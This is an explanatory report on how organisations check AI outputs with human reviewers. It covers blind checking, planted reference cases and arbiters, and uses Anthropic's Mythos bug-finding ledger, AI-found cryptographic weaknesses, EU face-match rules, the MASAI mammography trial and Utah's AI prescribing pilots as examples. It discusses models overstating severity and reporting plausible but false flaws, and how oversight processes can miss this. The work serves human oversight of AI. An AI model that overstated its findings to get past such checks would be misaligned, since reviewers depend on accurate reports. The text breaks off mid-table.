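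Organizations can also hide earlier verdicts, including whether anyone has checked a finding. If new findings and ones a colleague has already approved are in the same queue, checkers can't tell them apart and so can't relax on the approved ones. But hiding verdicts discards information. The University of Marburg's *Article on Sequential Collaboration published in the journal Decision* (2022) describes three experiments in which groups of four to six people answered general knowledge questions or located cities on maps. When each person saw the previous answer and could improve it, the final answer was about as accurate as the average of the same number of independent answers.

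Showing earlier answers may therefore be fine when an organization needs only a good final estimate. But if it treats agreement among checkers as evidence, it needs to know that they reached their verdicts separately. A chain of reviewers may also be less likely to correct a persuasive false finding than a wrong guess about a city's location.

Checkers should get the raw evidence as well as the model's argument, because the argument may leave something out. For a reported software flaw, that means the source code, the documentation and a way to run the program.

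An organization can use the false reference cases described earlier to measure whether people are paying attention. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The false cases also let the organization give each person feedback, and in the monitoring experiments, expecting feedback was enough to prevent shirking. The cases should include several kinds of mistakes, because people catch some more easily than others. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors, 63% of participants noticed an expired drug, and 55% noticed that a drug had the wrong strength or form. Participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check.

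Inserted fake cases take up checkers' time, and the organization has to keep a separate list of them so that nobody acts on one that checkers miss. If the fakes are crude, checkers may learn to recognize them and still miss realistic mistakes.

When checkers disagree, the case should go to someone who has not taken part in the discussion. Ideally, that person should see the evidence before learning who reached which verdict, because they may be tempted to side with the more senior colleague. An arbiter who receives only disputed cases knows that the checkers disagreed on each one. Adding some cases on which the checkers agreed would hide which ones were disputed, and would occasionally expose a mistake that both checkers had made.

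### When a checker needs the model's explanation

Hiding the model's reasoning can make a check worse or impossible. A flaw may depend on a rare sequence of memory allocations that would take an expert days to work out alone, and few people could reconstruct a long proof from its final theorem.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses raised accuracy by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

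The ranked lists were especially misleading when the model's first choice was wrong. Radiologists who saw them gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The rate was 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation and 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning therefore helped radiologists reject wrong answers little more than a bare diagnosis did. These rates come from only four to seven wrong answers in each format.

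Step-by-step reasoning may have had an advantage partly because the model's answers were more accurate in that format. The model was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. The advantage remained in one analysis that adjusted for accuracy. It was not significant in another that included only cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but that analysis excluded the cases where the format might have mattered most.

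Revealing information in stages can give an organization some of the benefit of an explanation while keeping the checker's judgment independent. The checker first sees the claim and the raw evidence, and records a verdict along with any test that could disprove the claim. The checker then reads the model's explanation and records whether the verdict has changed and why. The checker has a good reason to change the verdict if the explanation pointed to a line of code or a test result they had overlooked. If the checker moved from rejection to approval only because the argument sounded convincing, a second person should examine the evidence before reading that argument.

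## How AI labs check security and cryptography findings

AI companies search for flaws in software and encryption that the rest of the world depends on. Anthropic publishes counts showing how it divides human checks among software flaws. Outsiders know much less about who has checked its most serious cryptographic findings, because the company has kept those findings secret.

### From candidate to patch

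In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model especially good at finding security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within about a month. They can check such findings themselves because they know the code and can change it.

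Anthropic also scans open-source projects, where it has to persuade someone else to act. The model reports a candidate flaw. One of six outside security firms then reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers assess the report themselves and, if they agree, release a patch. A finding that goes through the whole process gets at least two human checks. The maintainers read the firm's report, so the second check isn't blind, but they know things about the software that the firm may not.

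Anthropic's public ledger shows how many findings had reached each stage by November 2, 2026. The May figures come from Anthropic and from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, which reports an analysis by Echo, a software supply chain company.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
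| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, the firms had reviewed more than three times as many findings as they had by May, but the models had also produced more candidates. The number that Anthropic had neither sent for review nor reported rose from about 20,000 to about 28,000.

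Most of the reports that maintainers received, 3,225 of 5,087, had no outside check. Anthropic sends some of these because maintainers ask for them. It doesn't say why they ask, but waiting for the outside firms' review leaves a real flaw open for longer, and someone who knows the code may be able to test a claim quickly. The firms also rejected only 367 findings, about one in 17 of those they reviewed. If a project's unreviewed findings are equally good, waiting would spare its maintainers only a few false reports.

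### What "confirmed" covers

The ledger counts a finding as confirmed if a firm judged it to be a real bug. The count includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker could never reach the faulty code. Anthropic includes them because it relies on the firms for this number, and only the maintainers can later decide whether a bug is worth fixing.

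This definition helps explain why the firms' rate is so much higher than curl's. Curl's maintainers accepted 11% of the November batch as vulnerabilities, but 91% of the batch were real bugs, which is close to the firms' rate. The two groups may have judged findings of similar quality by different criteria.

Anthropic also warns that a firm can mark a finding as true or false by mistake. How many of the 6,009 confirmed findings are false depends on how often the firms recognize false ones. If all 367 rejections are correct and the firms reject nine out of ten false findings, they have confirmed about 41 false ones. If they reject only half, they have confirmed about 367. Anthropic could find out which estimate is closer by mixing reference cases with known answers into the firms' work.

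The company considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of confirmations, although patches take time. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the findings reported to them. An unpatched finding may be false, unimportant or waiting for someone to work on it, so this figure is a poor measure of how many reports were true.

Anthropic has made its record of findings harder to rewrite. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash in a ledger. The hash is a short string of characters calculated from the finding's details, so when Anthropic releases those details, anyone can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches the published one. The hash stays in the ledger even if Anthropic withdraws the finding. But the November ledger had 7,349 entries, so most of the 37,966 candidates had never been added.

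### Findings that nobody outside has reviewed

Anthropic gives priority to findings of high or critical severity, so the 17% of candidates that the firms had reviewed by November were not a random sample. In May, roughly nine in ten reviewed findings had a high or critical rating from the model, compared with 27% of all candidates. Echo concluded that the confirmation rate may describe only the best candidates.

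We can't tell from the available numbers whether the rest are worse. By subtraction, people had reviewed only about 150 lower-rated findings by May, and these seem to have been confirmed about as often as the others. But nobody has said how Anthropic picked those 150. Even if every verdict so far was correct, the November counts are compatible with anywhere from 16% to 99% of all candidates being real bugs, depending on how many of the unreviewed ones are real. If half of them were, the overall rate would be 57%.

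Outside firms could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed candidates. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of real bugs among them all to within about five percentage points, and the firms reviewed more findings than that in an average month between May and November.

Bruce Schneier and David Lie raised a version of this objection in April in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, before Anthropic had published most of these counts. They noted that researchers testing similar models had found that a model can detect nearly every real bug and still report plausible flaws in code that is already correct. They also expected Mythos to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and medical devices. A confirmation rate from popular open-source projects may therefore poorly predict how many findings in hospital equipment would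 be true. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

### How often severity ratings survived

Reviewers agreed with Mythos about severity less often than about whether a bug existed. By May, people had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity. Nearly a third of the real bugs were therefore less serious than Mythos had estimated. Anthropic used the 62.4% rate to predict that nearly 3,900 of its 6,202 high- and critical-rated candidates would be real flaws of that severity. This assumes that the unreviewed candidates are similar to the reviewed ones.

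Schneier and Lie cite an earlier, higher figure from Anthropic, which said contractors had assessed the severity of 198 findings and agreed with the model 89% of the time. The two samples differ in size and perhaps in how Anthropic selected them, so the drop doesn't show that the model got worse.

Maintainers can be stricter than outside firms. For 27 findings with public CVE entries, Echo compared Mythos's ratings with those of independent scorers and maintainers. Fourteen ratings differed, and in 13 of these Mythos had overstated the danger. Only one of the eight findings that Mythos rated Critical kept that rating.

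One of the eight was a flaw in the storage software MinIO. The model rated it Critical, an outside firm rated it High, and MinIO's team settled on Medium because an attacker would already need a powerful credential and could only read data. Another was in Temporal Server, which runs long multi-step jobs for other programs. Its maintainers rated the flaw's severity 2.3 out of 10 because few attackers would have the privileged access it required. Help Net Security explains that severity depends on how people deploy a program and what an attacker needs beforehand, and source code reveals little about either. A second outside firm might have made the same assumptions about MinIO as the first, but one person at MinIO could correct both the firm and the model.

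Twenty-seven findings are a small sample, and those with public entries may not be typical. Still, an organization that prioritized repairs by the model's ratings would have ranked several of these flaws too high.

### What poor reports cost maintainers

When an AI company sends a false or exaggerated report, it shifts the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic acknowledges that open-source projects have been facing a flood of low-quality AI-written bug reports. Several maintainers told the company they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they could design patches. In May, high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch.

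Curl has received both poor and good reports. Its team spent several hours on the May report, which yielded one real vulnerability. The September flaw was reported with a ready-made way to trigger it, which can make a check quicker and more conclusive.

The firms' review can save maintainers work even when it rejects few findings, because maintainers would otherwise have to reproduce the bugs, look for existing fixes and correct the severity themselves. But the firms can't keep up either. By November they had confirmed about 4,100 findings that Anthropic had not reported to maintainers, partly because of limited capacity and partly, no doubt, because some were duplicates. Adding a second firm to each review would make that queue longer.

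### The lattice results

In November 2026 Anthropic had to check a different kind of finding. Much of today's encryption would fail against a large quantum computer, so governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based its main post-quantum standards on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One standard, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and another, ML-DSA, produces digital signatures. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster but might give an attacker something to exploit.

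An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Anthropic shared its results with several outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The cryptographers released their own statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day through the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel.

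The proof checker Lean had verified the proofs, which protects against gaps in the argument but not against misjudging what the theorem means for systems in use. To assess that, the cryptographers had to work out how much computation the attack would need against the standards as people actually run them.

The theorem leaves this open because it describes only how the number of steps in the attack grows. Each lattice in the standards consists of k components of size n. For a fixed k, the number of steps grows like n^(c log n) for some constant c. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is 256. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 8, so the attack takes about 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), steps. If c were 1, that would be 2^64 steps, few enough to alarm cryptographers, but if c were 16, it would be 2^1024, a number with more than 300 digits. A proof of the growth rate need not determine c.

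CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. It therefore needs much more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's ability to run.

It matters because making the components larger, by increasing n, would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. Doubling n from 256 to 512 would double the exponent in the cost of a typical exponential attack, but here the exponent would rise only from 64c to 81c. The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more components instead of larger ones, keeping n at 256.

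The reviewers used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost, so their assessment was not entirely independent of AI. A model could have missed a shortcut or made an arithmetic mistake that the reviewers also missed. Almost no such error would change the conclusion, because the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of more than 2^800 before the attack threatened the smallest version of ML-KEM, which is meant to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key. If the estimate had been 2^130, the reviewers would have needed to repeat it by other means.

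Two other assessments followed within days. Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) said in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that no practical attack exists and that people using the standards should do nothing for now. Ryan thought people who rushed to change keys or algorithms were more likely to lose data through a mistake than through the new attack. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

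These three checks are not fully independent. Ryan's reasoning cites Anthropic's own paper, which also calls the attack impractical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and NIST gave no details of how it reached its view. But anyone can look up the value of n in the published standards and read the theorem, so an outsider could check whether all three had made the same mistake.

No number of reviewers could establish that the attack will stay impractical. CIRG expects improvements soon, and says it is unclear whether these will make the standards easier to break. It recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put in. Anthropic had said that it found no better attack on the main systems that use unstructured lattices, and CIRG treated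 this as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. Such evidence is stronger the harder the company tried, so a report of finding nothing is difficult to weigh if it doesn't describe the effort.

### Weaknesses that remain secret

On December 2, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. These discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, and almost nobody outside the companies had seen them. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

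In a calmer joint statement the same day, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. They had made this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", so the companies that found the weaknesses also helped judge how dangerous they were. Those companies know the findings best, but they can't check their own work independently.

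On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves as the companies that had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses have always existed, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

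Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected algorithms, so outsiders tried to work out which they were. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, compared the NSA's advice with its usual recommendations. The advisory tells operators to look for several methods, including all but two types of elliptic curve, and accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda also reasoned that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the government announced no advance in quantum computers.

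The inference is plausible, but an agency could list unapproved methods in an inventory without having any new reason to distrust them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance doesn't describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other public hints, which agree only in part. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than most people do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. These accounts may come from the same few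 briefings and documents, so several people naming elliptic curves may amount to one piece of evidence.

### What two separate discoveries add

If two teams separately find the same weakness, that can be strong evidence that it is real, because neither team could have been misled by the other's argument. There are many ways to be wrong about a cryptographic system, so two teams are unlikely to report the same false weakness by chance.

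According to the joint statement, researchers at each company found weaknesses, but these may not be the same ones. If Anthropic found a flaw in one system and OpenAI found a flaw in another, only one company has found each flaw. Even if they found the same flaw, the two models may have learned from much of the same mathematical literature, and an error in a well-known paper could mislead both. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, as Kohli found with a panel of nine models.

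A direct test would help more than a third discovery. Researchers can often try an attack on a small version of a system, with a key short enough to break quickly, and measure how much longer the attack takes as the key gets longer. If the attack recovers keys that the testers chose at random and kept secret, a shared misunderstanding could hardly explain the result. The companies or the government may well have run such a test, but they have not said so.

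The public doesn't know whether Lean has verified any proofs, how many cryptographers outside the companies have examined the findings, or whether they worked separately. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy. NIST appears to have expressed confidence only in the published lattice results. UK officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), but they may have relied on what the Americans told them.

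The number of outside checkers could shrink further. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA had halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed conditions for resuming it, including security clearances and a first look at any findings. Such rules could keep a dangerous method from spreading, but they would also exclude many of the academics best able to find a mistake in it.

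If two companies found serious weaknesses within months of each other, that is good evidence that a third group with a similar model might find them too, possibly without telling anyone. This makes delay riskier, whether or not the two companies found the same flaw.

### Speeding up a migration and abandoning a standard

The government took urgent action on results that hardly anyone could inspect, but it took no action against ML-KEM or ML-DSA even though the results about them were open to everyone. This makes sense because the certainty an organization needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and that differs greatly between the two decisions.

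Federal agencies were going to stop using the older cryptographic methods anyway. In June 2026, Vought instructed them to carry out a presidential order that had already accelerated the move (*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). NIST published its transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. New purchases for national security systems had to be quantum-resistant from January 1, 30 days after the NSA's advisory (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). If the secret findings turn out to be wrong or exaggerated, the agencies will have done planned work early, but if the findings are right and the agencies wait, nobody can take back the data that adversaries copy in the meantime.

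Hybrid key exchanges further reduce the harm from a false alarm. The NSA's guidance allows a key exchange that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, and an attacker has to defeat both to read the data. An organization that adds ML-KEM to a curve it already uses therefore loses little security if the reported weakness doesn't exist, or if someone later breaks ML-KEM.

Abandoning ML-KEM would be harder to undo. Most web servers and browsers already support it, and their developers would have to agree on a replacement, test it and install it everywhere. Until then, many systems would fall back on older methods, which CIRG says a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack requires. Acting on a false alarm could therefore leave people less secure than ignoring it. Before withdrawing the standard, NIST would want strong evidence of an attack that works at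 n = 256, preferably from several teams that had independently estimated the resources it needs.

Moving faster is also risky. Soghoian warns that a hurried upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000, could take down important systems. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre asked for a "measured approach" for most users while urging organizations with sensitive data to speed up. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Another company could reasonably bring forward its own schedule because of their plans, but it would need better evidence before replacing a working payment system over a weekend.

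## Fixed numbers of human checks in policing and medicine

Police forces and hospitals often want a rule that staff can apply to every case without estimating probabilities. A European law requires two people to confirm certain face matches. Radiologists in a Swedish trial used an AI score to decide whether a scan needed one reader or two. A pilot program for AI prescribing in Utah reduces human review as the system builds a record.

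### Two people for each identification

Under Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, an organization may not act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Both need the necessary competence, training and authority. Remote biometric identification means recognizing people without their active involvement, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

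The two-person requirement also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception can therefore cover organizations whose mistakes could lead to someone being detained. Police in a country with such a law would not need the two confirmations that a stadium would need to turn away a banned fan. Article 26(10) would still prevent the police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a system's search of recorded footage.

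Nobody has to comply with the two-person rule yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The article doesn't define "separately". According to the Act's Recital 73, which isn't binding but helps courts interpret the rule, the two people may work for the same organization, and one may be the person operating the system. The recital also says that the rule shouldn't cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough.

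A log can show that two user accounts confirmed a match, but not that the second person worked without knowing the first one's verdict. If an operator confirmed a match, told a colleague "it's him" and asked for a second confirmation, the log would look the same as if both had worked alone. The Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate it.

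Two people checking an AI system's face match can make the same mistake even if they never speak to each other. Like the fingerprint search in the Mayfield case, the system may return a stranger who is an unusually close match, and both checkers then compare the same blurred image with the same lookalike.

### Wrongful arrests after face matches

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police had searched a database using a still from the shop's security video, and the software had ranked Williams's old driving licence photo ninth of 243 results. An analyst chose it as the best match and sent it to Detroit as an investigative lead, with a warning that it wasn't grounds for an arrest.

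Detroit police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. The contractor had seen the thief only on video. The police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. The analyst and the contractor had both judged how much Williams looked like the man in the video, so the line-up added only a second opinion based on the same evidence.

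In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a robbery and carjacking after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up. The witness this time was the victim, who had seen the people involved. But Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nothing in the victim's account suggested that the woman police were looking for was pregnant. Prosecutors dropped this case too.

A real eyewitness can still be misled because the search has already picked out a lookalike. Suppose that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If the police found the suspect in some other way, the witness might pick an innocent one 10% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds of guilt by 6. If a face search chose the suspect for looking like the culprit, the witness might pick an innocent one 40% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.5. (These rates are invented.)

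By January 2025 The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face matches. It found that police could have ruled out most of the eight people beforehand by doing basic work such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. Randal Reid, for example, spent six days in jail in Georgia over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. These cases show that several people can approve a match without anyone looking for evidence against it. They can't be used to estimate how often face matches are wrong, because nobody has published how many searches led to correct arrests, and some wrongful arrests may never become public.

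Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or put the person in a photo line-up without other reliable evidence linking them to the crime. Article 14(5) specifies how many people must check a match, not what other evidence they need, so an analyst and a trained colleague could have satisfied it in Williams's case by comparing the same two photographs.

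### One or two readers for each mammogram

European breast screening programmes have long had two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they disagree, they discuss the mammogram or a third radiologist decides. Two readings find cancers that one reader would miss, but they double the number of readings, and nearly all of these are of healthy women.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading in Sweden's national screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods and excluded 19 from the analysis, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). In the AI group, a commercial system scored each woman's scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1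 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could see the scores and the system's marks on suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier reports.

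| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening in the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the same figures. False positives hardly changed, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

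Some headlines reported that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%. The difference was only 11 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could explain it. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, but from even smaller numbers, so chance could explain that too.

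Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8% without it. That difference is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Most of the 76 would probably have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early helps if they would have become dangerous later, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would have exposed women to surgery or drugs without benefit. Results from later screening rounds could help distinguish these possibilities.

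### Why a score can replace many second readings

A second reader is most useful where the first is likely to miss something, and in breast screening that requires a cancer to be present. Suppose that 1,000 women include six with cancer, and that the AI gives its top score to 80 women, five of whom have cancer. Each cancer has a 25% chance of getting past the first reader, and a second reader catches half of those that do. (These numbers are invented.)

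- If a second radiologist reads all 1,000 scans, that person finds 6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75 additional cancers on average.
- If the second radiologist reads only the 80 top-scoring scans, that person finds 5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.63.

Using the score to assign second readers preserves 83% of the benefit with 8% of the second readings. But women whose cancers the AI scores too low lose a second reader because of its mistake. This could matter more than the example suggests, because lesions that are hard for AI are often hard for radiologists too. A single radiologist might also look less carefully at a scan with a low score. Interval cancers didn't rise noticeably in MASAI, so if either problem was large there, the benefits of AI support elsewhere made up for it.

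MASAI can't show how much of the improvement came from the rule for assigning readers. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's scores and marks while they read, which may have drawn their attention to cancers they would otherwise have missed. Separating the two effects would require a trial in which two AI-supported readers read every scan. MASAI also tested only one commercial system in one country's programme, so it provides limited evidence about other systems and populations.

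At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it provides no direct evidence about screening without radiologists, where nobody could correct a low score. AJMC quotes Gommers, a doctoral student at Radboud University, as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists so that they can do other clinical work.

### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

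In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. It serves adults with acne that isn't severe and can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, based on photographs of the face and answers to set questions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physician review has three stages:

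1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) adds that second-stage reviews are daily and the pilot lasts one year. It describes the second stage as "covering 500 patients", which could mean 500 in addition to the first 100.

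Reducing review normally depends on more than patient numbers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a system in a clinical pilot ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with the clinicians who check it, and a pilot that misses a benchmark can't advance. A company can propose benchmarks, but the office and the licensing agency have to approve them.

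Once the second stage begins, a physician's review can no longer prevent a bad prescription, but it can lead to a quick correction that limits the harm. Every prescription still carries a physician's name, so a pharmacist can't tell from the name whether a physician reviewed the case beforehand. Delaying the review is easier to defend for a skin cream that a patient can stop using than for a drug where one wrong dose could be fatal. Utah excludes controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients from its pilots, and the office says it requires more evidence as the risk rises.

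### What 100 faultless cases can rule out

Suppose the physician approves all of the first 100 prescriptions without finding an error. If the system's true error rate is p and errors occur independently, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. An error rate is ruled out with 95% confidence if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of p that satisfies:

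(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this limit the rule of three, which was used earlier for reference cases. With 100 faultless cases, the limit is about 3% (2.95% without the approximation).

| Faultless cases | Error rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 25 | above about 11% |
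| 100 | above about 3% |
| 250 | above about 1.2% |
| 500 | above about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | above about 0.1% |

A system that makes a mistake with one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first stage with a perfect record. If Nolla then treated 10,000 people, about 100 of them would receive a wrong prescription.

The rule also assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only half, 100 cases without a noticed error rule out only error rates above about 6%. The physician may well miss some errors because they see the AI's recommendation before approving the prescription. A blind check would give stronger evidence, and the extra work would be modest for 100 patients.

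A perfect record is unlikely anyway. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. At exactly 96%, the expected number of disagreements among 100 patients is four, and a trial with that result would mean the true rate could be as high as about 9%, at the same level of confidence. The company and the state need to record how serious each disagreement is, because some are not errors by the AI. Two physicians may reasonably prefer different creams, for example.

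### Whether the first cases resemble later ones

Utah has already tightened a similar rule for a pilot run by the company Doctronic, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. The original safeguards required physicians to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. According to the state's FAQ, the pilot could once leave its first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now needs 250 of its own.

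The change makes a large difference for less common drugs. If 250 faultless prescriptions had been split equally among ten groups, each group would have had 25, enough to rule out only error rates above 11%. With an uneven split, a rarely prescribed group might have had none. Having 250 faultless prescriptions in each group rules out error rates above about 1.2%, although a rarely prescribed group may take a long time to reach that number.

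Most of the early evidence on Doctronic concerns how often clinicians agree with it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system was generally too cautious. The comparison is useful because it would be unreasonable to expect the AI to match clinicians more closely than they match one another. But it does little to reveal mistakes that clinicians and the AI both make, such as renewing a drug that most physicians continue for too long.

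About three months into Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and every renewal still needed a licensed practitioner's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office said it was too early to draw firm conclusions. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and that the office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That reply answers concerns about patients in the first phase, but not about what happens after physicians stop approving each renewal.

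Later cases can also differ because the company updates its model or the app attracts different patients. The weekly sample in Nolla's third stage could detect this, but perhaps slowly. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update causes errors in 1% of cases, the chance of having seen at least one error is 18% after the first week, passes 50% in the fourth and reaches 95% in the fifteenth. A company could return to full review for another 100 patients after each major update.

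### Comparing the three designs

This workload comparison uses a hypothetical 10,000 cases in one year. The staged rule uses Utah's patient numbers and an assumed weekly sample of 20 for 50 weeks.

| Rule | Human checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two people for every case | 20,000 | Both may make the same mistake |
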